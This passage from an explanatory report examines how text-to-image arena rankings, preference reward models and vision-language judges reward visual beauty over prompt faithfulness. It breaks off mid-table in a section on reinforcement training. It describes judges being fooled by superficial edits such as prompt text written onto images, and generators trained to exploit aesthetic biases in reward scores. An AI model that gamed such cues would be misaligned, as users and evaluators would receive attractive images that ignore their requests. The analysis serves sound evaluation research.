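The text studies make it more plausible that people could overlook a missing sign or a wrong number of tulips in an impressive image. Hosking and colleagues' experiment is the closest parallel, but it concerned confident writing, which implies that the content is correct. Low sun and mist don't imply that an image matches its prompt, so they could distort judgments of prompt match less.

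Style control is harder to apply to images than to text. A program can count the words in an answer without judging its quality, but people, or a model trained on their ratings, have to rate beauty. A rater might find a picture more beautiful because it matches the prompt. Correcting for that rating would then remove some credit for faithfulness along with the credit for looks.

The objection about lost quality also applies differently to images. A longer answer can contain more of what the user asked for, but adding mist to a picture doesn't supply a missing sign. Correcting for beauty therefore makes sense if the ranking is supposed to measure faithfulness. If it is supposed to measure what people like, the correction removes something many of them want, whereas few people value length for its own sake.

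## Do arena rankings show which models follow instructions best?

An arena's ranking measures different things depending partly on the question voters are asked, and that question has varied. In 2024, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis opened a public image arena that asked visitors which of two pictures better reflected the prompt. In 2026, the company asks a private pool of evaluators which picture they prefer. Arena runs the other well-known image ranking, in which people vote on pictures made from their own prompts.

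### Who votes, and on what

Artificial Analysis's 2024 results were easy to read as a test of prompt following, because it asked participants for the image that "best reflects the prompt". But it described the resulting 45,000 votes as image preferences. *Image Generators in the Arena*, a 2024 news article, said that Midjourney v6 beat more than a dozen other models at making images that reflect their prompts. In ByteDance's evaluation a year later, the slightly newer Midjourney V6.1 followed prompts worst of six models, although its images were among the most beautiful. The competitors had changed, so the 2024 voters may have been right, but a halo effect could also have put Midjourney first.

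Artificial Analysis' *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes a more controlled procedure. The company writes its own prompts, spreads them evenly over ten uses, such as advertising and product shots, and nine capabilities, such as text rendering, layout and human anatomy, and replaces some of the prompts every month. Screened evaluators see two anonymous images and choose the one they prefer. They must view each image for a minimum time before voting, and short hints direct their attention to what the prompt is testing.

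Anyone can vote on Arena. Arena's *How It Works* tells voters to choose the answer that "best fits your needs". For image battles, Arena (2026) simply asks which image they prefer, and *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) still had that wording in November.

| | Artificial Analysis, 2024 | Artificial Analysis, 2026 | Arena, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | The public | Screened private evaluators | The public |
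| Prompts | The company's | The company's, refreshed monthly | The voter's own |
| Question | Which image best reflects the prompt? | Which image do you prefer? | Which image do you prefer? |

Arena's voters know what they wanted, but Arena doesn't instruct them to count the tulips. Artificial Analysis reminds its evaluators to look closely, since they judge prompts they didn't write. That reminder may be incomplete because each prompt has only one main capability tag. A hint about counting might lead an evaluator to check the number of tulips but overlook the missing sign.

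### Arena's categories and filter

In February 2026, Arena added seven overlapping categories to its image ranking after analysing more than four million prompts. The categories range from photorealistic and cinematic images (about 43% of prompts) to 3D modelling (about 10%). Arena also used a language model to filter out about 15% of prompts. Some asked for a written résumé or a video, and others contained no request for an image.

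After the filtering, strong models scored higher and weak ones lower, as we would expect from removing noise. Suppose a model wins 70% of votes on sensible prompts and 50% on noisy ones. If 15% of prompts are noisy, it wins 67% overall, a lead of 123 Elo points. Removing them raises its lead to 147 points. The filter widens the gaps between scores but doesn't change what voters reward, so if they favour beauty, that preference will also show more clearly.

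The categories show which kinds of prompt a model wins on, but not why it wins. Prompts in the text-rendering category ask for lettering, but a voter can still choose the picture with a misspelt sign because it looks better. In January 2026, Qwen-Image-2512 ranked 13th overall but sixth for portraits. It may follow portrait prompts unusually well, or it may draw attractive people. In Mannering and colleagues' simulated leaderboard, drawing attractive people was enough to change the scores.

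### How people read the standings

The next table shows the top five models in two rankings, both led by OpenAI's models. Arena's (2026) ranking is from 29 November and covers only the art category, while Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* is from September and covers all prompts. The scores aren't comparable between the rankings because each site sets its own baseline.

| Place | Arena, art prompts | Score | Artificial Analysis, all prompts | Score |
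|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | 1422 | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst (max) | 1195 |
| 2 | GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst (Medium) | 1418 | GPT Image 2.5 Flare (max) | 1189 |
| 3 | GPT-Image-2.5 Flare | 1391 | GPT Image 2 (high) | 1171 |
| 4 | MAI-Image-2.7 | 1376 | Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | 1153 |
| 5 | GPT-Image-2 (Medium) | 1375 | MAI-Image-2.6 | 1148 |

People often treat a high arena ranking as evidence that a model follows instructions well. When GPT Image 2 led Arena by more than 240 points in April 2026, Duke University's *A New Top Banana* (2026) attributed the lead to how the model handles prompts, planning where objects go and checking the spelling before it draws. A lead of 240 points means winning about 80% of votes. Better prompt handling may well be part of the reason, but better-looking pictures could win a model just as many votes. The figure was also early. Arena's *Leaderboard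 Changelog* (2026) shows that Arena revised the model's score two weeks after adding it, to reflect votes from all its users.

Developers make similar claims. Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2.5 launches at No. 2 for image editing on Arena* presents the model's results on the site as evidence of strong "prompt adherence, visual quality, and controlled image modification". The company's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports that the next version gained 79 points overall and 91 on text rendering. The newer model may spell better, but its text-rendering score could also have risen because its images look better.

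Developers also have some control over which models appear. According to Arena's *FAQ*, they can test unreleased versions on the site under code names, and a version's score becomes public only if the developer decides to release it. If a developer tests five equally good versions and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 12 points too high on average, just by luck. Arena reduces this problem by marking such scores as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the release. New votes remove the luck but not the effect of selecting for voters' taste, so if the version with the most dramatic lighting won the test, it will probably keep winning.

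### How a less faithful model can lead

A small example shows how much faithfulness a model can give up and still rank higher. Suppose that model A draws more beautiful pictures than model B, which adds 0.8 to its Bradley–Terry score. Each requirement that A misses and B meets costs A 0.25. If A misses two, the gap between them is

$$s_A - s_B = 0.8 - 2 \times 0.25 = 0.3$$

and A's share of the votes is

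$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-0.3)} \approx 0.57$$

So A wins about 57% of votes and leads by about 52 Elo points.

| Requirements that only A misses | Gap in scores | A's share of votes | A's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 69% | +139 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 63% | +96 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 57% | +52 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 51% | +9 |
| 4 | −0.20 | 45% | −35 |

Model A falls behind only when it misses a fourth requirement. The penalty of 0.25 is invented, and it could mean that voters don't much mind omissions or that they often don't notice them.

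An arena averages over many prompts, which can obscure even the result in the last row. Suppose 70% of prompts are easy and A meets every requirement on them, but it misses four requirements on each of the other 30%. It wins 69% of votes on the easy prompts and 45% on the demanding ones, or 62% overall. That puts it 84 points ahead, although it loses most of the votes on demanding prompts. With the same voters, B would draw level only if about 79% of the prompts were demanding. A ranking therefore depends on the mix of prompts as well as on what voters value.

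This matters for how Artificial Analysis retires prompts. For each vote, it treats the model with the higher overall rating as the favourite. If favourites win on a prompt no more reliably than chance would predict, it flags that prompt for retirement. This sensibly removes prompts that don't distinguish between models, but it can also remove prompts that produce a near-tie because beauty and faithfulness have cancelled out, as in the row with three missed requirements. Dropping those prompts and keeping the ones where A wins 69% of the time would make A look stronger than it is.

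### Thirty questions per prompt

Comparing arena rank with faithfulness directly requires a separate measure of faithfulness for the same models. Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) provide one in *Arena-T2I Hard*. They selected 310 prompts that Arena users had submitted between January and March 2026, favouring very long prompts with many requirements. Two Google models then produced a checklist score for each system. Gemini 3 Pro turned each prompt into yes/no questions, about 30 on average, and Gemini 3 Flash answered them for each image.

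The prompts are hard even for the best system. One prompt was for a full-body portrait of a young woman with two pupils in each eye, a particular tattoo on her right collarbone, a lip ring and dozens of other details. The image from Gemini 3 Pro Image, also known as Nano Banana Pro, failed about 17 of the 74 checks, including those for the pupils, the lip ring and the exact wording of the tattoo.

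The next table gives the results for all 11 systems, along with the overall Arena ranks and scores that Ban and colleagues report. The last column adds each system's score from Artificial Analysis's September ranking, matched by name.

| System | Checklist score | Arena rank | Arena score | Artificial Analysis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 0.855 | 3 | 1244 | 1100 |
| Grok Imagine Image | 0.849 | 8 | 1170 | 1020 |
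| GPT Image 1.5 | 0.796 | 4 | 1242 | 1105 |
| Recraft V4 | 0.787 | 29 | 1109 | 983 |
| Wan 2.6 | 0.768 | 21 | 1132 | 1015 |
| Nano Banana | 0.768 | 14 | 1152 | 986 |
| GPT Image 1 | 0.722 | 27 | 1115 | 1010 |
| Imagen 4 Ultra | 0.680 | 17 | 1148 | 997 |
| Imagen 4 | 0.659 | 22 | 1130 | 910 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 0.609 | 15 | 1151 | 944 |
| Ideogram 3.0 | 0.523 | 42 | 1049 | 897 |

Recraft V4 ranked 29th on Arena but fourth of the 11 models for faithfulness, while HunyuanImage 3.0 ranked 15th on Arena but tenth for faithfulness. Ban and colleagues conclude in their abstract that high arena rankings "fail to predict faithfulness", but in the body of the paper they make the milder claim that arena rank is a weak proxy.

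### Does arena rank really fail to predict faithfulness?

The milder claim fits the table better. The rank correlation between the checklist scores and the Arena ranks is about 0.65, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The three systems that rank highest on Arena are also the three most faithful, and Ideogram 3.0 is last on both lists.

Without the three leading models, however, the correlation drops to about 0.11 among the other eight. Leaving out the best models narrows the range, so some drop is expected, but this one is large. Someone choosing among those eight, perhaps because the leaders cost too much, would have learned almost nothing about faithfulness from Arena rank.

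Neither figure is precise. With 11 systems, a correlation of 0.65 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9, and with eight systems, 0.11 is compatible with anything from about −0.7 to 0.8. The 0.65 figure also depends heavily on individual systems. Removing Recraft V4 raises it to 0.79, and removing HunyuanImage 3.0 as well raises it to 0.89.

Ranks can also make a small difference look large. HunyuanImage 3.0 was 14 places above Recraft V4, but its 42-point lead means winning about 56% of votes. The seven systems between the leaders and Ideogram 3.0 all scored within 43 points of each other on Arena, so modest differences in looks could easily reorder them. Their checklist scores ranged much more widely, from 0.609 to 0.787. HunyuanImage 3.0 failed 39% of the checks and Recraft V4 only 21%. Voters still slightly preferred HunyuanImage 3.0, so something other than this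 kind of faithfulness must have made up the difference.

Ban and colleagues suggest that HunyuanImage 3.0 may have won votes because its images were beautiful, but they didn't measure how good the 11 systems' images looked. It might also have won votes by producing fewer malformed hands, or by doing better on the shorter prompts that most people type.

### Long prompts, an automated judge and Arena's own researchers

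The prompts average 2,522 characters, compared with 617 in a random sample of about 10,000 prompts from the same source. A model could follow ordinary prompts well but miss instructions in very long ones, so its Arena rank and its checklist score could both be right.

Ban and colleagues also ran the 11 systems on two older tests of prompt following, DPG-Bench and DSG, which use simpler prompts. The rank correlations with Arena are 0.67 and 0.62, so the long prompts don't seem to explain why the overall correlation isn't higher. They may explain the result for Recraft V4, though, which came sixth on DPG-Bench and eighth on DSG. HunyuanImage 3.0 did badly on both, tying for ninth on DPG-Bench and coming last on DSG, so it is the better example of a model that voters like more than its faithfulness would suggest. This evidence is limited, because most systems score above 0.9 on both tests and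 small differences decide the order.

The automated judge makes mistakes, but probably not enough to produce the pattern. Ban and colleagues compared several judges with a human annotator on 1,810 questions about 100 images, and Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human 93% of the time. Its errors were mostly lenient. It and the next-best judge passed roughly one in six of the requirements the human failed. If the judge is equally lenient with every system, the true differences between systems are larger than measured and the order is the same. However, all 100 images came from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, an older and weaker generator, and mistakes in the newest models' images may be harder to spot.

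A judge that favoured some systems would be a bigger problem. The judge, the model that wrote the questions and the top-scoring system all come from Google. When Ban and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rewrite the questions, no system moved by more than one place, but they kept the same judge. Google's two Imagen models came only eighth and ninth, which is some evidence against favouritism. Still, Gemini 3 Pro Image led Grok Imagine Image by just 0.006, so even a slight bias could have decided first place.

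Six of the nine researchers work at Arena, so they had access to the prompts. They published a result that reflects badly on Arena's ranking, although one might expect employees to defend it. But Arena's income comes from selling evaluations to model developers and other businesses, and it reports that its annualized run rate reached $100 million within eight months. A finding that votes alone aren't enough could help it sell more detailed tests.

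Ban and colleagues compared two rankings built from different prompts and different images. Arena could run a much better comparison with data it already has, by applying the checklist to both images in each past vote and counting how often the more faithful one won. It could then look separately at pairs in which the less faithful image looked better. With thousands of votes, the result would no longer depend on one or two unusual models.

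### A ranking that agrees better with the checklist

The Artificial Analysis ranking is closer to the checklist scores. Its rank correlation with them is about 0.8 across all 11 systems. Without the three leaders, the correlation is 0.5 to 0.6, depending on which listed version of HunyuanImage 3.0 we use. Recraft V4 still ranks lower than it does on the checklist, but HunyuanImage 3.0 ranks near the bottom on both.

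The company's procedure may be the reason. Hints and a minimum viewing time should help evaluators notice omissions, and the company's evenly spread prompts often test counting, lettering and layout, which have right answers. But with so few systems, the difference between 0.65 and 0.8 could easily be due to chance. The September ranking is also later than the one Ban and colleagues used and may cover slightly different versions of some models.

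Artificial Analysis's ranking seems sensitive to procedure. Earlier in 2026, when it was still based on votes from users, HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 was third and Cosmos3-Super-Text2Image (agentic) fifth. By September, they were 28th and 48th. New competitors explain only part of the fall, since 13 of the models above HiDream in September had come out before June. The company now uses different voters and a revised statistical method, and it counts only votes on its current set of prompts, so we can't tell which change mattered most. The drop shows that a place near the top can depend on who votes and on which prompts, but not that HiDream follows prompts badly.

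### What an arena vote is good for

An arena can be useful without measuring faithfulness. A vote on Arena comes from someone who typed a request, looked at two results and chose the better one. That person knows whether a requested detail, such as a sign, mattered, which can't be learned from a checklist or a hired evaluator. In March 2026, Arena began accepting votes for its video ranking only from the person who had submitted the prompt.

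A prompt can also ask for beauty. One of Arena's published examples asks for a misty morning in a Danish village, with a vintage bicycle, a black cat with visible whiskers and the look of an award-winning photograph.

Even so, the voter may not know every detail of the prompt. In the random sample of Arena prompts, the median prompt produced 17 yes/no questions, more than most people would check before voting. Some voters may not have written their own prompts. Another of Arena's examples ends with "Chapati dal are more easily generated than abstract 'quick meals,'" which reads like chatbot advice that the user pasted in with the rest. Such a voter probably had a general picture in mind and would be happy with any image close to it.

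Voters' satisfaction can also fade after they vote, but an arena records only their first reaction. A shopkeeper may choose the misty bicycle on the site and notice only at the printer's that the sign they asked for is missing.

Arena (2026) suggests using its rankings to compare models across tasks, identify their strengths and weaknesses, and find the best one for a particular field. How well this works depends on the task. Someone choosing a model for casual pictures can reasonably start at the top of the list, because the voters had similar aims and patience. A company that wants its users to like the first image they see can also start there.

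When an omission would be a serious problem, as in diagrams, packaging or a flyer with an address on it, the ranking is better used to make a shortlist. In Ban and colleagues' data, the three highest-ranked systems were also the most faithful, so shortlisting them would have worked well. Rank was not a good way to choose among the other systems, and a buyer would learn more by running 20 of their own prompts through each candidate and checking the details. An arena score also doesn't justify a developer's claim about prompt adherence, even when it comes from a category such as text rendering.

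## Do reward models and automated judges share the preference for striking images?

An arena needs thousands of votes to rank a model. Developers who want to evaluate every generated image use software instead, usually a preference reward model or a vision-language judge. A preference reward model learns from human votes, so it may also learn the voters' biases. A vision-language judge is a general-purpose model that a developer asks how well an image fits its prompt. It doesn't need votes on images, but it may have biases of its own.

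### From an image and a prompt to one number

A preference reward model starts with an encoder, which converts the image and the prompt into long lists of numbers. Older reward models use CLIP or BLIP as the encoder, both of which were trained to match images with captions, while newer ones use a vision-language model. A final step reduces the lists to a single score, *r*(*x*, *c*), for image *x* and prompt *c*.

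Developers train the model on pairs, each made up of a prompt, the image a rater chose (*x_w*) and the image the rater rejected (*x_l*). The usual method is the Bradley–Terry formula, with two images in place of two arena competitors. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, give the quantity that training minimises, called the loss, as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x_w, c) - r(x_l, c)\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

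where 𝔼 is the average over all pairs. If the model scores the striking bicycle 0.85 above the plain one, it predicts that the striking one wins 70% of the time. The loss is 0.36 if the rater did choose it and 1.21 if the rater chose the plain one, so training corrects wrong predictions more strongly.

The loss contains no information about why the rater chose an image. Suppose training produces a model whose scores equal 2.5*b* + *f*, with beauty *b* and faithfulness *f* as before. The plain bicycle scores 2.0 and the striking one 2.85. But a picture of a lighthouse, with a beauty of 0.8 and a faithfulness of 0, also scores 2.0. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell the plain bicycle, which follows the prompt, from the lighthouse, which ignores it. A real reward model doesn't calculate *b* and *f* separately, so its developers can't look them up either.

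The training pairs make this worse because the two images often differ in style, faults and correctness at once. As Su and colleagues point out, a model can therefore predict the votes well from the images' appearance without learning to check them against the prompt. Reward models for chatbots similarly turned a weak preference for length into a strong one, and a preference for beauty may be just as easy to learn.

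Some developers now train separate scorers for different qualities. *WeLM-Image* (2026) uses four, for prompt match, aesthetics, lettering and naturalness. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) puts prompt match first because "a visually stunning image that ignores the specified content is a failed generation". It adds a scorer for portraits because its developers consider facial attractiveness critical, so this system rewards good looks partly by design.

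### What PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv3 learned from

The next table compares three widely used reward models. The dataset sizes come from *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025).

| | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | CLIP | BLIP | Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model |
| Dataset | Pick-a-Pic | ImageRewardDB | HPDv3 |
| Comparisons | 584,000 | 137,000 | 1.17 million |
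| Who chose | Users, on their own prompts | Hired annotators | Hired annotators and Midjourney users |
| Images | Mostly Stable Diffusion and its variants | Mostly Stable Diffusion and its variants | 16 generators and real photographs |

HPSv3 also predicts an average and a spread for each image instead of a single score, so a doubtful vote affects it less. This raised its accuracy from 70.6% to 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic, and by less than a percentage point on three other test sets. The spread measures uncertainty about a preference, but doesn't show whether the preference came from the image's beauty or from how well it followed the prompt.

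Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each of HPSv3's newly annotated pairs, and Ma and colleagues trained only on pairs where confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. This filter removes careless votes. But raters are also likely to split when one picture is prettier and the other is more faithful to the prompt, so the filter may have removed many of the pairs that could teach a model how to weigh beauty against faithfulness.

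On the HPDv3 test set, the aesthetics predictor, which ignores the prompt, picks the image people preferred 59.9% of the time, while CLIP does so 48.6% of the time, slightly below chance. Looks may decide more of the votes now that most generators get the main objects right. CLIP may also be too crude to identify the more faithful of two nearly faithful images.

### Can reward models check a prompt?

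To test this, Su and colleagues had each reward model score the same image with two captions, one right and one wrong, and counted how often the right caption scored higher (guessing would give 50%). Because the image is the same, its beauty can't favour either caption.

| Model | Who does what to what (Winoground) | Position (WhatsUp) | Counting (CVBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 55.4% | 48.9% | 57.8% |
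| ImageReward | 56.8% | 52.0% | 55.6% |
| PickScore | 54.6% | 50.6% | 52.8% |
| HPSv2 | 54.2% | 50.0% | 56.2% |
| HPSv3 | 66.9% | 85.9% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, no preference training | 83.4% | 97.0% | 70.5% |

The three older reward models did much better, at 81% to 96%, when the wrong caption added or replaced an object. They might therefore detect that the bicycle picture has no sign, but they would be close to chance on which side of the bicycle the cat is on.

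HPSv3 did better than the older models but worse than Qwen2.5-VL, and Su and colleagues conclude that learning from votes weakened its ability to read images. The comparison isn't exact, because Ma and colleagues say they built HPSv3 from the earlier Qwen2-VL. But Su and colleagues also trained a smaller Qwen model on ImageRewardDB, and it too got worse at reading images. Changing fewer parameters during training helped only slightly, and averaging the trained model with the original didn't help.

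The Bradley–Terry loss compares only images made from the same prompt. Adding 5 points to every score for one prompt would not change the model's predictions, so training does not require scores for different prompts to be on the same scale. Some of the failures in this test may therefore come from mismatched scales rather than an inability to read the image.

Su and colleagues' remedy is to put pairs like these into the training data. In terms of the weighted sum, the beauty of the image cancels and leaves

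$$r(x, c_1) - r(x, c_2) = w_f\,\big[f(x, c_1) - f(x, c_2)\big]$$

so the model can reduce its loss only by learning about faithfulness. A reward model trained on a mixture of both kinds of pair predicted human votes about as well as existing models and read images much better. When they used it to pick the best of several candidate images, scores on GenEval, a test of objects, counts and positions, rose by an average of 4.0%. Here all the candidates came from the same prompt, so mismatched scales can't explain the gain.

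### When the prompt asks for an ugly picture

How much weight a reward model gives to beauty is easiest to see when the prompt asks for an unattractive image. In *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 300 captions from the COCO photo collection so that each requested two to four faults, such as blur, dull colours, poor lighting or a negative mood. They took the faults from the descriptions of bad ratings in the guidelines for *VisionReward*. People do ask for such pictures, for example in satire, anti-war art and experimental photography.

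Ten generators each made one image from the original caption and one from the rewritten prompt. Qwen3-VL, a large vision-language model, then judged which image better fit the rewritten prompt. In a check with 18 people and 40 images, the model's choices matched the human choices 92% of the time, excluding ties.

| Generator | Extra training | Second image fitted the rewritten prompt better |
|---|---|---|
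| Nano Banana | Not disclosed | 99.0% |
| Flux Krea | The Krea team's own taste | 78.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval version | Prompt following | 72.3% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | None (base model) | 71.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | None (base model) | 70.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore version | PickScore | 68.7% |
| PrefFlux | Prompt following | 59.7% |
| Playground 2.5 | Aesthetics | 58.0% |
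| Flux Dev | Probably some for aesthetics | 56.0% |
| DanceFlux | HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 36.3% |

When DanceFlux was asked for an ugly picture, the result fitted the request no better than an ordinary picture in 64% of cases. Even a small improvement counted as a success, so the table may overstate how well some generators did. When the prompt asked for faults, HPSv3's scores for how good the images looked fell by 9.4 points for Nano Banana but by only 1.1 for DanceFlux. When Guo and colleagues gave DanceFlux one of Nano Banana's ugly images and the same prompt to work from, it cleaned the image up. Flux Krea did so too, but to a lesser extent.

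The researchers gave the reward models the same pairs of images with the rewritten prompt. HPSv3 scored the more faithful image lower in 62% of pairs, and PickScore did so in 15%. The judge's mistakes can't account for HPSv3's result. Even if 15% of the judge's verdicts were wrong and correcting them all helped HPSv3, it would be right in only 53% of pairs.

Guo and colleagues ran a more controlled test with faces, having Nano Banana generate a happy face and then edit only the emotion. When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 scored the angry face higher in 19% of cases. It did better with fear (32%) and sadness (44%), but BLIP, which has no preference training, scored the matching face higher at least 79% of the time for all three emotions.

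Like the request for an unattractive face, these prompts are an extreme case, because a beautiful image violates them. They still show that HPSv3 can favor conventional beauty strongly enough to override an explicit instruction.

### Real paintings

Guo and colleagues also scored real art, including abstract works. They had Qwen3-VL write a factual caption for each painting and gave both to the reward models. HPSv3 gave Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.73, even though the caption specified Fauvism, the style the painting helped to found. Ordinary images from Nano Banana averaged 12.1, with a standard deviation of about 3. Some reward models also scored a larger set of about 10,000 artworks in many styles lower than images from early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4.

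This is weaker evidence than the tests with paired images, because each painting had its own caption and the models' training didn't put scores for different captions on one scale. The models may also have seen few photographs of paintings. Guo and colleagues reply that the cause of the low scores doesn't matter much, because a generator trained on them will learn to avoid these styles. That is a fair point about the consequences, but it doesn't show that the paintings score low because they lack conventional beauty.

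### The opposite complaint

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that reward models built on CLIP and BLIP give beautiful, detailed images scores that are too low. They divide the information in an image *v* into the part it shares with the prompt *t* and the part it adds, such as texture and atmosphere:

$$I(v) = I(v;t) + I(v \mid t)$$

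They then describe CLIP's score as roughly

$$\text{CLIP}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,I(v)}}$$

Suppose a prompt contains 4 units of information. A plain image shows all 4 and adds 5, so it scores 4/√(4 × 9), or 0.67. A richer image shows the same 4 and adds 12, so it scores 4/√(4 × 16), or 0.50. Both follow the prompt completely, but the richer one scores lower because it adds more detail that isn't in the prompt. The formula is only an analogy, since CLIP compares two lists of numbers and doesn't measure information, but it shows how mist and fine fur could lower a score for prompt match.

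CLIP's own scores fit this account. When Ba and colleagues had a language model enrich the prompts given to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, the images' average CLIP score fell from 0.340 to 0.326, while their aesthetic score rose. The average ImageReward score also fell, from 0.955 to 0.914. The average PickScore hardly changed, going from 22.03 to 22.01, whereas training the generator to increase PickScore raised it by about 0.7.

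In a second test, the models scored a rich image and the image that a Pick-a-Pic user had preferred. PickScore gave the rich image the higher score in 75% of pairs and HPSv2 in 72%, so these two models don't generally mark down rich images. However, Ba and colleagues ranked the rich images first without any human votes on them, on the assumption that enriched prompts and strong generators produce better images.

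They made a similar assumption about faithfulness. They trained their new reward model, ICT, on labels that gave every rich image full marks for containing what the original prompt asked for, without anyone checking. A rater under a halo effect would make the same mistake, and a model trained on such labels could learn to give a striking image of a bicycle full marks whether or not it includes the requested sign.

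### Can both findings be right?

The table shows results from the two papers, which used different tests on overlapping sets of models. They used slightly different versions of HPSv2 and may also have used different CLIP models.

| Model | Scored the richer image higher (Ba and colleagues) | Scored the image that fitted the ugly prompt higher (Guo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 52.8% | 91.3% |
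| BLIP | 48.4% or 58.3%, depending on the scoring method | 96.5% |
| ImageReward | 58.0% | 76.2% |
| PickScore | 75.4% | 85.1% |
| HPSv2 | 71.6% | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | not tested | 38.1% |

These findings are compatible, because CLIP and BLIP learned to match pictures with captions, so extra beauty does little to raise their scores and may lower them. Training on votes then adds a reward for beauty. In ImageReward the two tendencies seem to roughly offset each other on rich images, while in HPSv2 the reward for beauty is stronger. CLIP's penalty for unrequested detail may also have helped it in Guo and colleagues' test, where many of the faithful images presumably had little detail.

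PickScore did well on both tests, so a model can score rich images highly and still take a request for ugly ones into account. It was trained on votes from people who had typed the prompts themselves, while HPSv2 was trained on votes from annotators told to put beauty first. This may explain the differences between the two models, though their training images also differed.

With the bicycle pictures, the same two tendencies might cause the mist to lower a CLIP score but raise an HPSv3 score. Neither change would be evidence about the tulips.

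### Vision-language judges

Asking a vision-language judge only about prompt match should keep beauty from affecting its score. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*. They made 500 images with DALL·E 3, often changing part of the prompt first so that the image would differ from the original request in a known way. They then edited the images without changing the scenes depicted, for example by brightening some and adding boxes around the objects or the text of the prompt to others. Eight judges scored the prompt match before and after these edits.

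The table shows how much the average score changed for five of the judges. The first three columns are for indoor scenes, where the effects tended to be largest, and the last is for pictures of people with a beauty filter applied to their faces.

| Judge | Brighter | Prompt written on image | Boxes around objects | Beauty filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +3.1% | +6.2% | +13.2% | −0.6% |
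| GPT-4.1-mini | +9.1% | +10.9% | +0.4% | +2.9% |
| GPT-4o | +13.7% | +44.1% | +80.2% | −8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | +1.9% | +7.5% | −0.7% | +3.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | +12.3% | +107.5% | +28.4% | +3.8% |

Some of the large percentage increases start from low scores, such as GPT-4o's 80% increase, from 1.14 to 2.05. Even so, drawing a box around two tulips doesn't satisfy a prompt for three, and few people would rate an image higher because the prompt was written on it.

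The beauty filter, the closest of these changes to visual impressiveness, had no consistent effect. Four of the eight judges raised their scores and four lowered them, and the average change was about −0.1%. Hwang and colleagues see a marked preference for filtered faces in most of the open models, but with 100 images and changes this small, chance could explain the pattern. Brightening the images raised scores more consistently, perhaps because it made objects easier to see. The study didn't test the effect of adding low sun, mist or fine detail, so how judges respond to a more striking scene is still unknown.

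Neither warning the judge nor asking it to reason step by step helped much. Brighter images gained 6.2% when GPT-4.1-mini was told to ignore superficial changes, compared with 5.9% without the warning, and 5.7% when it was asked to reason step by step. Comparing images in pairs didn't solve the problem either. In four of the five kinds of scene, a set of images that had been level with its rival or behind it moved ahead once altered.

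These judges are now old, but tests from 2026 suggest that some weaknesses persist in newer ones. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) had judges compare written answers to questions about images. They tended to favour the more informative answer even when it contradicted the image and they could spot the contradiction if asked. The paper's measure of this bias was over 30% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and over 50% for the other models. Making the answers equally long reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Those judges were choosing between texts, so a judge of generated pictures may not favour visual detail as strongly. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark for judges, includes a test with text written over the image.

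### Does replacing people remove the bias?

The available evidence suggests that a vision-language judge is less influenced by beauty than HPSv3. In Guo and colleagues' check, Qwen3-VL chose between an ordinary picture and one with the requested faults, and it nearly always agreed with people about which fitted the prompt. GPT-5 Chat agreed with Qwen3-VL on 85% of the pairs that Qwen3-VL hadn't called a tie. The wording probably helped, since both models were asked which image matched the prompt, not which was better. A judge asked for an overall preference might well behave more like a reward model.

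But such a judge makes mistakes that people wouldn't, and it tends to repeat them. If one rater in five misses the extra tulips, a majority of five raters will usually catch them, but asking the same judge five times may only repeat its mistake. Different judges fail in different ways, so a safeguard that works for one can make another worse.

*When the Judge Acts* (Seo, 2026) tested automated judges on picking the best of several images for each of 300 prompts about particular cultures. A judge with 4 billion parameters picked the first image shown in 49% of cases, compared with 28% expected by chance, and its choice often changed when the images were reordered. Keeping only the choices that stayed the same after reordering made its results much better. A judge with 8 billion parameters had almost no such bias, and the same filter mostly removed good choices.

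## What happens to instruction following when image models are trained on human preferences?

Developers can use a judge's scores to pick the best of several images, which leaves the generator unchanged, or to retrain the generator to make more images that score well. If the scores favour looks over following the prompt, the retrained generator may do the same. Users would then get attractive images that don't match their prompts, even if they would have chosen more accurate ones.

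### How a generator learns from a reward

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, describe a training method that several later experiments use. The generator makes a group of images from one prompt, with some randomness at each step so that the images differ. A reward model scores each image. The training program then calculates each image's advantage, which is how far its score *r* lies above or below the group average, in standard deviations:

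$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The program adjusts the generator to make images with a positive advantage more likely and images with a negative advantage less likely. It then repeats the process with new prompts, often for a thousand steps or more.

Suppose a generator makes four pictures from the bicycle prompt, and the reward model's scores equal 2.5*b* + *f*, as in the earlier example.

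| Picture | Beauty | Checklist score | Reward | Advantage |
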